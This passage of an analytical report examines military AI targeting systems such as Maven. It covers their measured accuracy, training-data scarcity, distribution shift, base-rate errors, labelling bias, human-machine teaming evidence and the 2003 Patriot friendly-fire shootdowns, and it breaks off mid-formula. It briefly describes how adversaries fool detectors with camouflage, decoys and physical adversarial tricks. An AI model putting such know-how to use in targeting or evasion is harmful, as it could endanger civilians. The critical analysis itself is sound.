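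Official totals show how the pace changed during the campaign that Central Command (CENTCOM) called Epic Fury. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the number of targets struck at about 6,000 after 13 days. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 after 29 days and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. The daily averages below are approximate because the totals are rounded.

| Days of the war | Targets struck in the period | Average per day |
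|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The pace fell by more than three-quarters, but Maven is unlikely to have slowed. A campaign usually opens with targets planners have listed in advance, and its pace later depends on aircraft, munitions and how many worthwhile targets remain. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces engaged them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day, which is a better guide than the first day's total to how many targets the military could handle at short notice, although it also depends on how many appeared.

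All of these figures measure how much work was done in a given time, not whether the targets were correct. If 99% of 13,000 strikes hit what the planners believed they were hitting, 130 did not. At 95%, the number of mistakes would be 650. A strike on a school, as at Minab, adds as much to the total as a strike on a missile battery. Klare reports that the White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings. To measure accuracy, investigators would need to establish what had been at a random sample of the sites struck. To find out what the software missed, they would also need to examine sites that nobody struck.

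*How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) cites Central Command's statement that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90% by 25 March. Caine said that US strikes had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences. If these figures are right, the campaign achieved a good deal militarily, and rapid targeting may well have helped. But bombers, interceptors and intelligence collected over many years also contributed, and launches may have fallen partly because Iran was saving its missiles. These figures don't show how the campaign would have gone with slower software.

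### Ukraine's Delta, and warnings for aircrews

Ukraine's battlefield data system, Delta, could provide better evidence, because Ukrainian forces use it in a long war against a capable enemy. But the brief description by Kahn and colleagues doesn't show how much time it saves or how often its recommendations are right. A useful study would compare similar units before and after they adopted Delta, including how often they attacked the wrong target. Even then, changes in the supply of drones and shells could distort the comparison.

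AI has reportedly sped up work outside targeting. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes how US special operations airmen used AI in the Iran war to send threat intelligence to drones and crewed aircraft. The intelligence was Top Secret, so someone first had to convert it to a lower classification that the crews could receive, which used to take people 20 to 30 minutes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee that nine crew members with AI "bots" could now do this and get the result into a cockpit in two or three seconds. He also said that data indicated the tool had saved many aircraft, but Seck gives no number or method of estimation.

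The claim about speed is easy to believe, and speed matters here because a warning about an air-defence battery is of little use to a pilot who flew past the battery 20 minutes ago. But even a fast tool needs testing for its most serious errors. A false warning may cause no more than a detour, while a missed warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft, and a careless conversion could expose a secret source.

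Maintenance offers quicker feedback and less harmful mistakes. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) includes predictive maintenance among the service's uses of AI. In a hypothetical example, software predicts from vibration readings that a pump will soon fail. A mechanic spends an hour inspecting it, finds it sound and records the false alarm. After a few hundred inspections, the squadron knows how far to trust the warnings. It can also learn from pumps that fail without warning, whereas an army may never learn about a launcher that its software missed. Flight safety still limits what the squadron can hand over to software, because using it to cancel required inspections is much riskier than using it to schedule extra ones.

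### Are people and AI better together?

Almost every system described so far leaves the final decision with a person, on the assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tests this assumption with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

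To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

Here the two $\bar{x}$ terms are average scores, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), and $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. A positive $g$ means the team did better. The value of $g$ was 0.64 when teams were compared with people alone, and −0.23 when they were compared with either people or AI alone, whichever did better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a team would therefore average about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than the better of the two.

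The result depended on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, teams beat both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). One pair of tasks, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, shows how this can happen:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
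| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI got 27 of 100 bird pictures wrong, and the people working with it corrected a net 17 of those mistakes. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

The third DASH experiment doesn't show whether people improve the software's plans by revising them, because the published results compare people with software and leave out the plans that people approved or revised with its help. If software really makes valid plans 97% of the time and a tired junior officer does so 48% of the time, letting that officer rewrite the plans might well make them worse, though an experienced planner who knows about infrared sensors and cloud could improve them. A direct test would have to score people alone, software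 alone, and people using software on the same problems.

Later work mostly supports the 2024 finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been disappearing. It also cites an experiment in which teams failed to beat the AI alone on examples unlike its training data, where human help might seem most useful.

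The disadvantage persisted with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. Teams again did better than people working alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever partner did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure is worse than the 2024 figure, but the margins of error overlap. It also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues audited only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

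The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, however, reports that mixed groups of people and AI models diagnosed more than 2,100 realistic written cases more accurately than groups of only people or only AI models. The mixed groups did better because people and machines made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. For example, if three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. This benefit may not carry over to an officer who approves a machine's recommendations on a screen, because seeing the machine's answer before forming a view makes independent errors less likely.

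The experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that human review automatically makes a machine's predictions more accurate. But they measure performance on set tasks, not the values behind a decision, so they don't show that armies should remove people wherever software scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone.

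### What the successful tasks have in common

The most promising arrangement in the meta-analyses is for people and AI to do different parts of the work. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show an effect. By 2026 there were enough studies to link this arrangement with better results than either people or AI achieved alone. The link may not be causal, since experiments that divide the work can differ in other ways. But it fits the military cases, where Maven finds and forwards images while analysts confirm them, and the special operations tool converts intelligence while the crew decides where to fly.

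In these cases, the machine also has a narrow task and works with data that somebody has prepared. The winning planning tool used a short set of documents that its makers had organized and that contained all the information it needed. An intelligence database with thousands of entries of different ages is much harder to organize. Soldiers or operators were also close enough to the developers to report faults, such as the algorithm's problems with the weather, and get them fixed.

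AI helps most with tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A planner may need 16 minutes to find aircraft with enough fuel, the right weapon and a clear route, but perhaps one minute to check a proposed plan for all three. A mechanic can check a prediction that a pump is worn by opening a panel. A building identified from above is harder to check. An officer may need new imagery, a search of other records and as much time as the original analyst had to check the label properly. If the officer skips that work, the decision will be faster, but the review will add little to its accuracy.

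## How do training data limit military AI?

An officer who can't check a model's label has to rely on the model, which learned from examples that other people chose and labelled. Good examples are scarce in war, and many show a different place, season or enemy from the one an army now faces. In her history of Project Maven, the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, explains that people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle, while the ground in Afghanistan was dusty and yellow. Stale operational data cause a different kind of failure. Better training would not have corrected the old record of the school in Minab, for example.

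### Why good examples are scarce

Defense One pointed out in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than footage of pedestrians and streetlights, which a driverless-car company can film whenever it needs more. Major wars are rare, and pictures of a launcher on parade do little to help a model recognize one under trees. Armed forces also tended to collect whatever was useful at the time, so they may have a lot of overhead video but very little from other angles.

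In a March 2026 article carried by Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate. Camouflage also skews the training data, because an army photographs the launchers it finds, so its collection will contain too many badly hidden ones.

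A picture is useful for training only if somebody knows what it shows. Armies often can't find out, because the site is in enemy hands or the vehicle is now wreckage. They learn even less about what their software missed. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers, a detector finds 60, and nobody finds the other 40. The army's records will show only the 60 launchers that the detector found, so a test on those records would give the detector a perfect score.

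Some useful data never reach the developers. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, it found that the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. The team obtained such data after some resistance from the navy, and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, warships and buoys. Secrecy also restricts who can work on the problem. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that a colleague of Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video for the demonstration that won approval for Maven.

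Militaries lack suitable training examples rather than data in general. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the imagery side of Maven, stores more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud, according to its director's speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Training one algorithm might take only 10,000 images, by Manson's account, but each needs an accurate label. Even a huge archive may not contain 10,000 images confirmed to show one type of launcher in snow.

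### When conditions change

In distribution shift, pictures $x$ and their correct labels $y$ follow one joint distribution in the training data, $P(x,y)$, and another in the field, $Q(x,y)$. The appearance of things can change while their labels stay the same, as when snow covers a tank. How often things appear can change, as when launchers make up half of the training pictures but only 1% of the vehicles on a road. The correct label for the same picture can also change, as when fighters start driving a type of pickup that only farmers drove before.

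Training rewards any pattern that lowers the error on the training pictures, even one that has little to do with the object the model is meant to recognize. If everyone in footage from Afghanistan is a dark shape on pale ground, a model can do well in training by looking for such shapes, but that pattern is of little use in a jungle.

In Somalia in 2017, Maven's early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, and more than half of their detections were wrong. In Afghanistan the next year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The software improved, but in Ukraine it struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An analyst would still recognise these tanks, but they may look very different from the intact ones in the training data.

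In 2021, the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that performed well with data from a sensor at a slanted angle and only one surface-to-surface missile to find. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, positioned almost directly overhead, with several missiles to find. Major General Daniel Simpson said that accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", while the program's confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data. Military Times later said the result occurred in "real conditions", but the original report describes a test. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the result doesn't show which change reduced accuracy the most.

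The false confidence is worse than the low accuracy, because a commander can allow for low accuracy if the scores reflect it. Suppose the system gives a vehicle a 90% chance of being a launcher, but the true chance is 25%. A commander who considers a wrongful strike and a missed target equally bad would strike, although striking has three times the expected loss of holding fire. Examining the score more closely wouldn't help her, because it doesn't indicate that the camera angle is new.

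Automatic targeting works better in some wars than in others. Matviyuk thinks it works in large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged, and Iran's fixed military sites may fit that description. Maven's training data also emphasised deserts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, and much of Iran is desert. Maven may therefore have recognised objects better in Iran than in Ukraine, but good results in Iran would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a war over Taiwan.

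### How accurate is Maven?

In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

An overall figure like 60% depends heavily on the mix of test pictures. Suppose Maven's accuracy in bad conditions was 30%. If bad conditions made up a tenth of the test, it must have scored about 63% in good conditions. If they made up half, it must have scored 90%. The 60% alone is therefore not enough to judge how accurate Maven is on a clear day, and it shouldn't be used at all to judge accuracy in a snowstorm. The published summaries also don't separate objects that Maven missed from those it labelled wrongly.

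The figures also don't show that people are always better. Shortly before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Analysts who trained on Afghan footage might also do worse in the Philippines, but the published comparison doesn't cover this. These cases are a good argument for using the software to look for people near a target, but a weaker one for trusting it when it finds nobody.

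Maven has probably improved since 2024, but no newer accuracy figures from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page describes Maven's accuracy as high. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but then recommended measuring progress by how quickly the models run. He reported that their delay had fallen by 80% in a year, which is useful but doesn't show whether the labels were right. The introduction to the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) says that key details of the AI war in Iran remain largely hidden. The number of people relying on the software has grown to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

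### Why most alerts can be wrong

Most alerts can be false when launchers are rare, as in the earlier example of the drone fleet, and a test that contains too many launchers will hide the problem. Suppose a detector finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. Its results on 10,000 vehicles depend on how many of them are launchers:

| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
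|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

If a detector scores 95% on a test where half the vehicles are launchers, that score is a poor guide to how it will perform on a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. Developers have good reason to include so many launchers in the test, because they need plenty of examples to measure how many the detector misses.

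Let $b$ be the base rate, $s$ the share of launchers that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. The odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher are then

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{s}{f}.$$

With these error rates, an alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by $0.90/0.05 = 18$. When half the vehicles are launchers, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. When 1% are launchers, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99, a probability of 15%.

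A classifier's score needs the same correction. Suppose half of the training pictures in the drone example showed launchers. The score of 84% corresponds to odds of 5.25 to 1. If only 1% of vehicles in the area are launchers, and launchers and other vehicles look as they did in training, the odds fall to 5.25 to 99, or about 5%. The commanders with thresholds of 50% and 90% should then both hold fire. Anyone who knows the base rate can easily make this correction, but an army usually has to guess how many launchers an enemy has hidden in an area.

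Other evidence can help a great deal. If a radio intercept points to a road where a fifth of the vehicles are launchers, 82% of alerts will be right. At a base rate of 1%, if a second sensor with the same error rates but independent errors also flags a vehicle, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 15% to 77%. Running the same model again on the same picture adds nothing, because it will make the same mistake. To make 90% of alerts right at that base rate by improving the detector alone, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

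The problem also arises when software searches a landscape. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to Manson. If the software makes one decision about each ten-metre square, it makes 10,000 decisions per square kilometre, so ten mistakes are an error rate of only 0.1%. Over 100 square kilometres, however, it would produce 1,000 false detections. The 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, so analysts presumably discarded far more detections than they sent.

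### People missing from the data

Some kinds of people and buildings are rare in the training data even though they are fairly common in the war zone. Bruun and Bo (2025), summarising work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, write that a system may then mistake civilians for threats or fail to detect them. For example, if wheelchairs rarely appear in the training data, software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may miss the people who use them. An officer who relies on that estimate may then approve a strike he would otherwise have cancelled.

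An average accuracy figure can easily hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose developers test a detector on 10,000 people, 50 of whom use wheelchairs. It finds 98% of the others but only 10 of the 50. Its overall score is 97.6%, although it misses four out of five wheelchair users. To show this, developers would have to report the result for each group separately, and the result for wheelchair users would be fairly uncertain because only 50 were tested.

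*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), an earlier SIPRI paper, gives similar examples, all hypothetical. Software trained to recognise protected buildings using examples of Western churches may miss other places of worship. A model of weapon effects based on male bodies may misjudge the harm to everyone else, and a threat detector trained in the countryside may be inaccurate in a city. Blanchard and Bruun describe the humanitarian effects of bias in military AI as relatively underexplored, and their paper draws on interviews and earlier literature, not measurements of military systems. The concern is plausible because civilian facial recognition systems have identified people with darker skin less reliably than those with lighter skin.

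They also point out that "bias" has no agreed meaning. Some researchers use it for any skew, such as a driverless car driving best in London because it learned there. Others reserve the word for unfair treatment of a group. The first meaning can lead developers to aim for the best average performance, which a system can achieve while failing a small group. Bruun and Bo argue that addressing unfair bias may be a legal duty, because the law of war requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

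### Who counts as a combatant?

Adding more examples of people to the data doesn't help if the examples are labelled wrongly. Vehicles are relatively easy to label, and experts who disagree about a blurred picture can look for a sharper one. But whether a man without a uniform is a fighter depends on what he does and for whom, and there may be no picture that shows this. The person who labels him may be a contractor thousands of kilometres away who has never been to the country.

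Developers use proxies, which are observable things that stand in for what they want to know. Bruun and Bo imagine a system that treats the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them too. Similarly, a group of men with rifles might be hunting or attending a celebration. Age and sex are also tempting proxies. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the practice, older than current AI, of treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. A model trained on records from such operations would learn the same assumption.

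Careless mistakes are easier to deal with than consistent ones. Suppose labellers reverse 10% of two-way labels at random, and the true chance that a picture shows a launcher is $p$. With enough pictures, a good model will learn to estimate the chance of the label "launcher" as

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.8p + 0.1.$$

This is above 50% whenever $p$ is, so the more likely label stays the same, although the model's confidence estimate is wrong. More data won't correct a consistent labelling mistake. If labellers mark 100 men at a compound as fighters and only 40 of them are, a model can reproduce every label and still be wrong about 60 men. It will also get a perfect score on a test that uses labels from the same people.

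An "uncertain" category would help, because labellers who must choose between "fighter" and "civilian" will sometimes guess. But it would leave fewer examples for training, and someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to label a man a fighter. That decision involves judgment about whom an army may attack, even if everyone treats it as routine data preparation.

### Learning from the machine's own labels

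Labelling training data by hand is slow, and NGA already receives millions of model-generated detections a day. Reusing these detections as training labels can save time, and it can work well when people check them properly. Public sources don't show how much Maven relies on this method.

An officer's approval may count as confirmation even when nobody has checked the alert. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Suppose a model produces 1,000 alerts, 200 of them false, and officers carefully check only one in ten. They would remove about 20 false alerts and accept the other 180. If developers then train the next model on the 980 accepted alerts, about 18% of the examples labeled as launchers will be something else. The new model is likely to repeat these errors because they consistently involve whatever the old model tended to mistake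 for launchers. A test based on accepted alerts would make both models look better than they are.

Past surveillance can have a similar effect. Blanchard and Bruun note that even an accurate record of known terrorist cells will contain more from places that forces watched more closely. Suppose two districts each contain 50 cells, but drones spend 80% of their time over the first. If they find cells in proportion to that time, they might record 40 in the first district and 10 in the second. Software that assigns drones according to those records would send 80% of them to the first district. The next set of records would seem to confirm the pattern, although both districts have the same number of cells. To discover this, someone would have to send more drones to the second district.

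### Deception and unforeseen failures

An enemy can deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in the open but only 30% of those under a certain kind of cover. If a tenth of launchers have that cover, the detector finds about 89% overall. If the enemy learns of the weakness and covers every launcher that way, it finds only 30%. Average accuracy in past operations is therefore a poor guide to performance against an enemy who is trying to cause errors. An enemy can also use cheap decoys to increase the number of false alarms that analysts must examine.

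Civilian experiments show that small changes to an object can fool an AI system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports that researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign and caused a Tesla to accelerate to 85 mph. Other researchers put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified it as an iPod. Current models may well resist these tricks, but that doesn't prove they have no other weaknesses.

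Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that data problems will inevitably cause failures that can't be anticipated. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the common problems as incomplete data, poor-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and those met in deployment. Testing can't cover every combination of these problems. If a detector finds every launcher in 300 test pictures, its developers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. But that holds only for pictures taken in the same conditions, and an enemy may create conditions that no tester thought of.

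UNIDIR's work concerns autonomous systems, whereas a decision-support system leaves a person to catch the error. Holland Michel doubts that this is always enough. He gave Popular Science the hypothetical example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports a very low chance of civilians in an area. Soldiers who acted on the report might not know it was faulty or have time to check. Holland Michel shows that some failures will surprise people, but not how many. A system with unforeseeable failures could still make fewer mistakes than the people it assists, so an army has to compare the two on each kind of task.

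### What better data can and can't repair

Synthetic data are artificial pictures or video, often generated from real examples. They are useful when an object is rare but its appearance is well known. A developer with an accurate 3D model of a launcher can generate pictures of it from above, in fog or half hidden by trees, each with a correct label. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) cites US Army Research Laboratory work on using such data to detect people. In the Air Force case, synthetic overhead views might have prevented much of the failure if they had matched what the second sensor recorded.

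Developers can only generate synthetic examples of what they know or can guess. If they don't know how an enemy hides a launcher, the hiding places they invent may not include the right one. A model may also learn to rely on details of the simulation that real pictures lack. If the original examples left out wheelchairs, or labeled every armed man as a fighter, the synthetic ones may well have the same flaws.

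Units can train models in the field on real pictures of the enemy and terrain they currently face. Whitworth described GAMBLER, an NGA system that lets units build a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A unit that moves from desert to jungle could photograph the jungle, but it would still have to label the pictures. At 15 seconds a picture, 10,000 labels would take one person about 42 hours, though adapting an existing model usually needs far fewer. Spending longer on labeling won't reveal what was inside a vehicle that drove away. Retraining may also make the model worse in the conditions it handled before, and the enemy can change tactics again.

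Fast retraining is hard to combine with careful approval. NGA launched a pilot accreditation scheme in August 2024 and had accredited two imagery models by May 2025. Retraining changes a model, so if a unit retrains an accredited model overnight, the earlier evidence of its accuracy may no longer apply.

To fill the gaps in who appears in the data, militaries would need to collect more broadly and use more varied teams of labellers. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that broader collection can mean more surveillance of the people it is supposed to protect. To train a system to recognise local gatherings or ways of dressing, an army would have to film them, and it could use the same footage to track individuals. Broader data and more varied labellers also can't settle disputes about who counts as a combatant.

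Newer general-purpose models may reduce the need for special data. They are trained on a far wider range of pictures than a classifier built from 10,000 drone images, so they should make fewer mistakes in jungle or snow. Whitworth said NGA was starting to train the best industry models on its own reporting. No public test shows how much this has improved recognition in war, and ordinary pictures don't show what a secret weapon looks like.

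Another approach is to let the system decline to answer when a picture is too uncertain. Suppose that a second look would settle the question at a cost of $R$. With $p$, $C$ and $M$ as in the formula for the strike threshold, the system should decline when $R$ is smaller than the expected cost of striking and also smaller than that of holding fire:

$$R < \min\{(1-p)C,\; pM\}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad and a second look is a tenth as bad as either, the program should decline to answer whenever $p$ is between 10% and 90%. This works only if $p$ is well calibrated. In the Air Force test, a rule to decline below 80% confidence would probably have let many wrong answers through, because the program's confidence was so high.

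Developers can add a separate check that measures how much a picture differs from the training data. It might have caught the change of angle, and it should detect snow if the training data contain none. But it can't catch an error that labellers made consistently, because a picture of a man they would have wrongly called a fighter resembles the training data. Declining to classify pictures also gives people more work. If a system declined on 1% of a million detections a day, analysts would have 10,000 extra pictures to review. Most of these would come from bad weather and unfamiliar terrain, where people are also more likely to make mistakes.

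## What must people understand about a system to catch its errors?

An officer who has time to check only some of a program's answers has to know which ones to doubt. In the drone example, an officer who sees the label "launcher, 84%" might understand four different things about the program behind it:

- what it was built to check, such as the shape of a vehicle but not the age of a map
- what data it has, such as one overhead picture and no radio intercepts
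- when it tends to fail, such as in snow or at a new camera angle
- why it gave this particular output, such as a long tube on the back of the vehicle

Research on explainable AI has concentrated on explaining particular outputs, but there is little evidence that these explanations help people catch errors. There is a stronger case for teaching people what a system checks, what data it lacks and when it fails, although this case rests more on accident investigations than on experiments. Wrong beliefs about what a system checks can do harm, as when users expected Maven to flag stale records.

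### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. The crew see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

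A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The battery crew also lacked data. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery nearby, and they had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft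 used. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.

Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment and said the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes of the shootdown.

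An explanation of the label would probably not have saved the Tornado. An accurate one might have read "descending towards you on a missile's flight profile, no reply to the identification signal", which would have made the crew more confident in the label. It would have been more useful for them to know that friendly aircraft could fit the profile and that a missing reply was weak evidence.

The more often friendly aircraft fail to reply to an identification query, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence of a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. If the starting odds that an object is a missile are roughly 1 to 4,000,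 and missiles never reply, then a missing reply raises the odds to 1 to 40 when 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, but only to 1 to 400 when 10% fail. The rest of the evidence would have to come from the object's flight profile, and the criteria for matching a missile's profile were very broad. A crew can't work this out in a minute, but an instructor can teach them the result beforehand.

### A false missile and a misunderstood order

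After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led its work on the shootdowns, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the other shootdown happened under this arrangement.

Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either didn't know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. This was a mistake about what the system would do next, and explaining the false track would not have corrected it.

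Patriot's overall record was good. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine successful. Ten of the launches were at what the system classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correct. The only launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. These numbers are tiny, but they show why success with one kind of target was a poor reason to trust the system with another. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

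Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. The crews did what the Army had taught them. He had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when to check it more closely. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking.

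The Army then began to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also added a setting that prevents a launch without an operator's explicit consent. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

More technical instruction may not solve this. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, noted that most air defence training still favoured technical knowledge of the system over decision-making. They built computer exercises around difficult decisions, and soldiers who tried them reported significant improvement in 6 of 11 areas. These were self-ratings, so they don't show that the soldiers would catch more false alarms. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns to flaws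 in how the military buys systems and develops software, which crew training would not remove.

### Why modern models are opaque

People programmed Patriot's criteria, so an engineer could in principle have looked up why the Tornado met them. A modern image classifier has no such list. Training sets its weights, and usually no single weight contains a rule like "a long tube means a launcher". A person reading one weight per second without a break would need almost four months to read a model with 10 million weights, which is small by current standards. She would then have a complete description of the arithmetic but probably still couldn't say why the model called a crane a launcher.

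Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice if someone with enough time and skill could understand it, but its users lack one or both. Frequent retraining makes this worse, because a new version may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can work out what its parts mean. Wood and Rebera think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Patriot's criteria were opaque only in practice, but this made little difference to a crew who had never learned how broad they were.

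### How the main aids work

Developers offer several aids to people who have to use opaque models. The simplest is a confidence score. Raw scores are often badly calibrated, so developers can run the model on labelled examples that were not in its training data and compare its scores with how often it is right. If only 70% of the answers with a score of about 90% are right, they replace 90% with 70%. Isotonic regression, a common method, adjusts the whole range of scores without ranking a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. Users can learn from a corrected score how often answers like this one are wrong, but not why. The score is also reliable only in conditions similar to those of the examples, which is why the US Air Force's test program could report such high confidence at a new camera angle.

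Another aid highlights the parts of a picture that affected the answer most. A popular method called LIME divides the picture into regions, hides different combinations of them and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\text{score} \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

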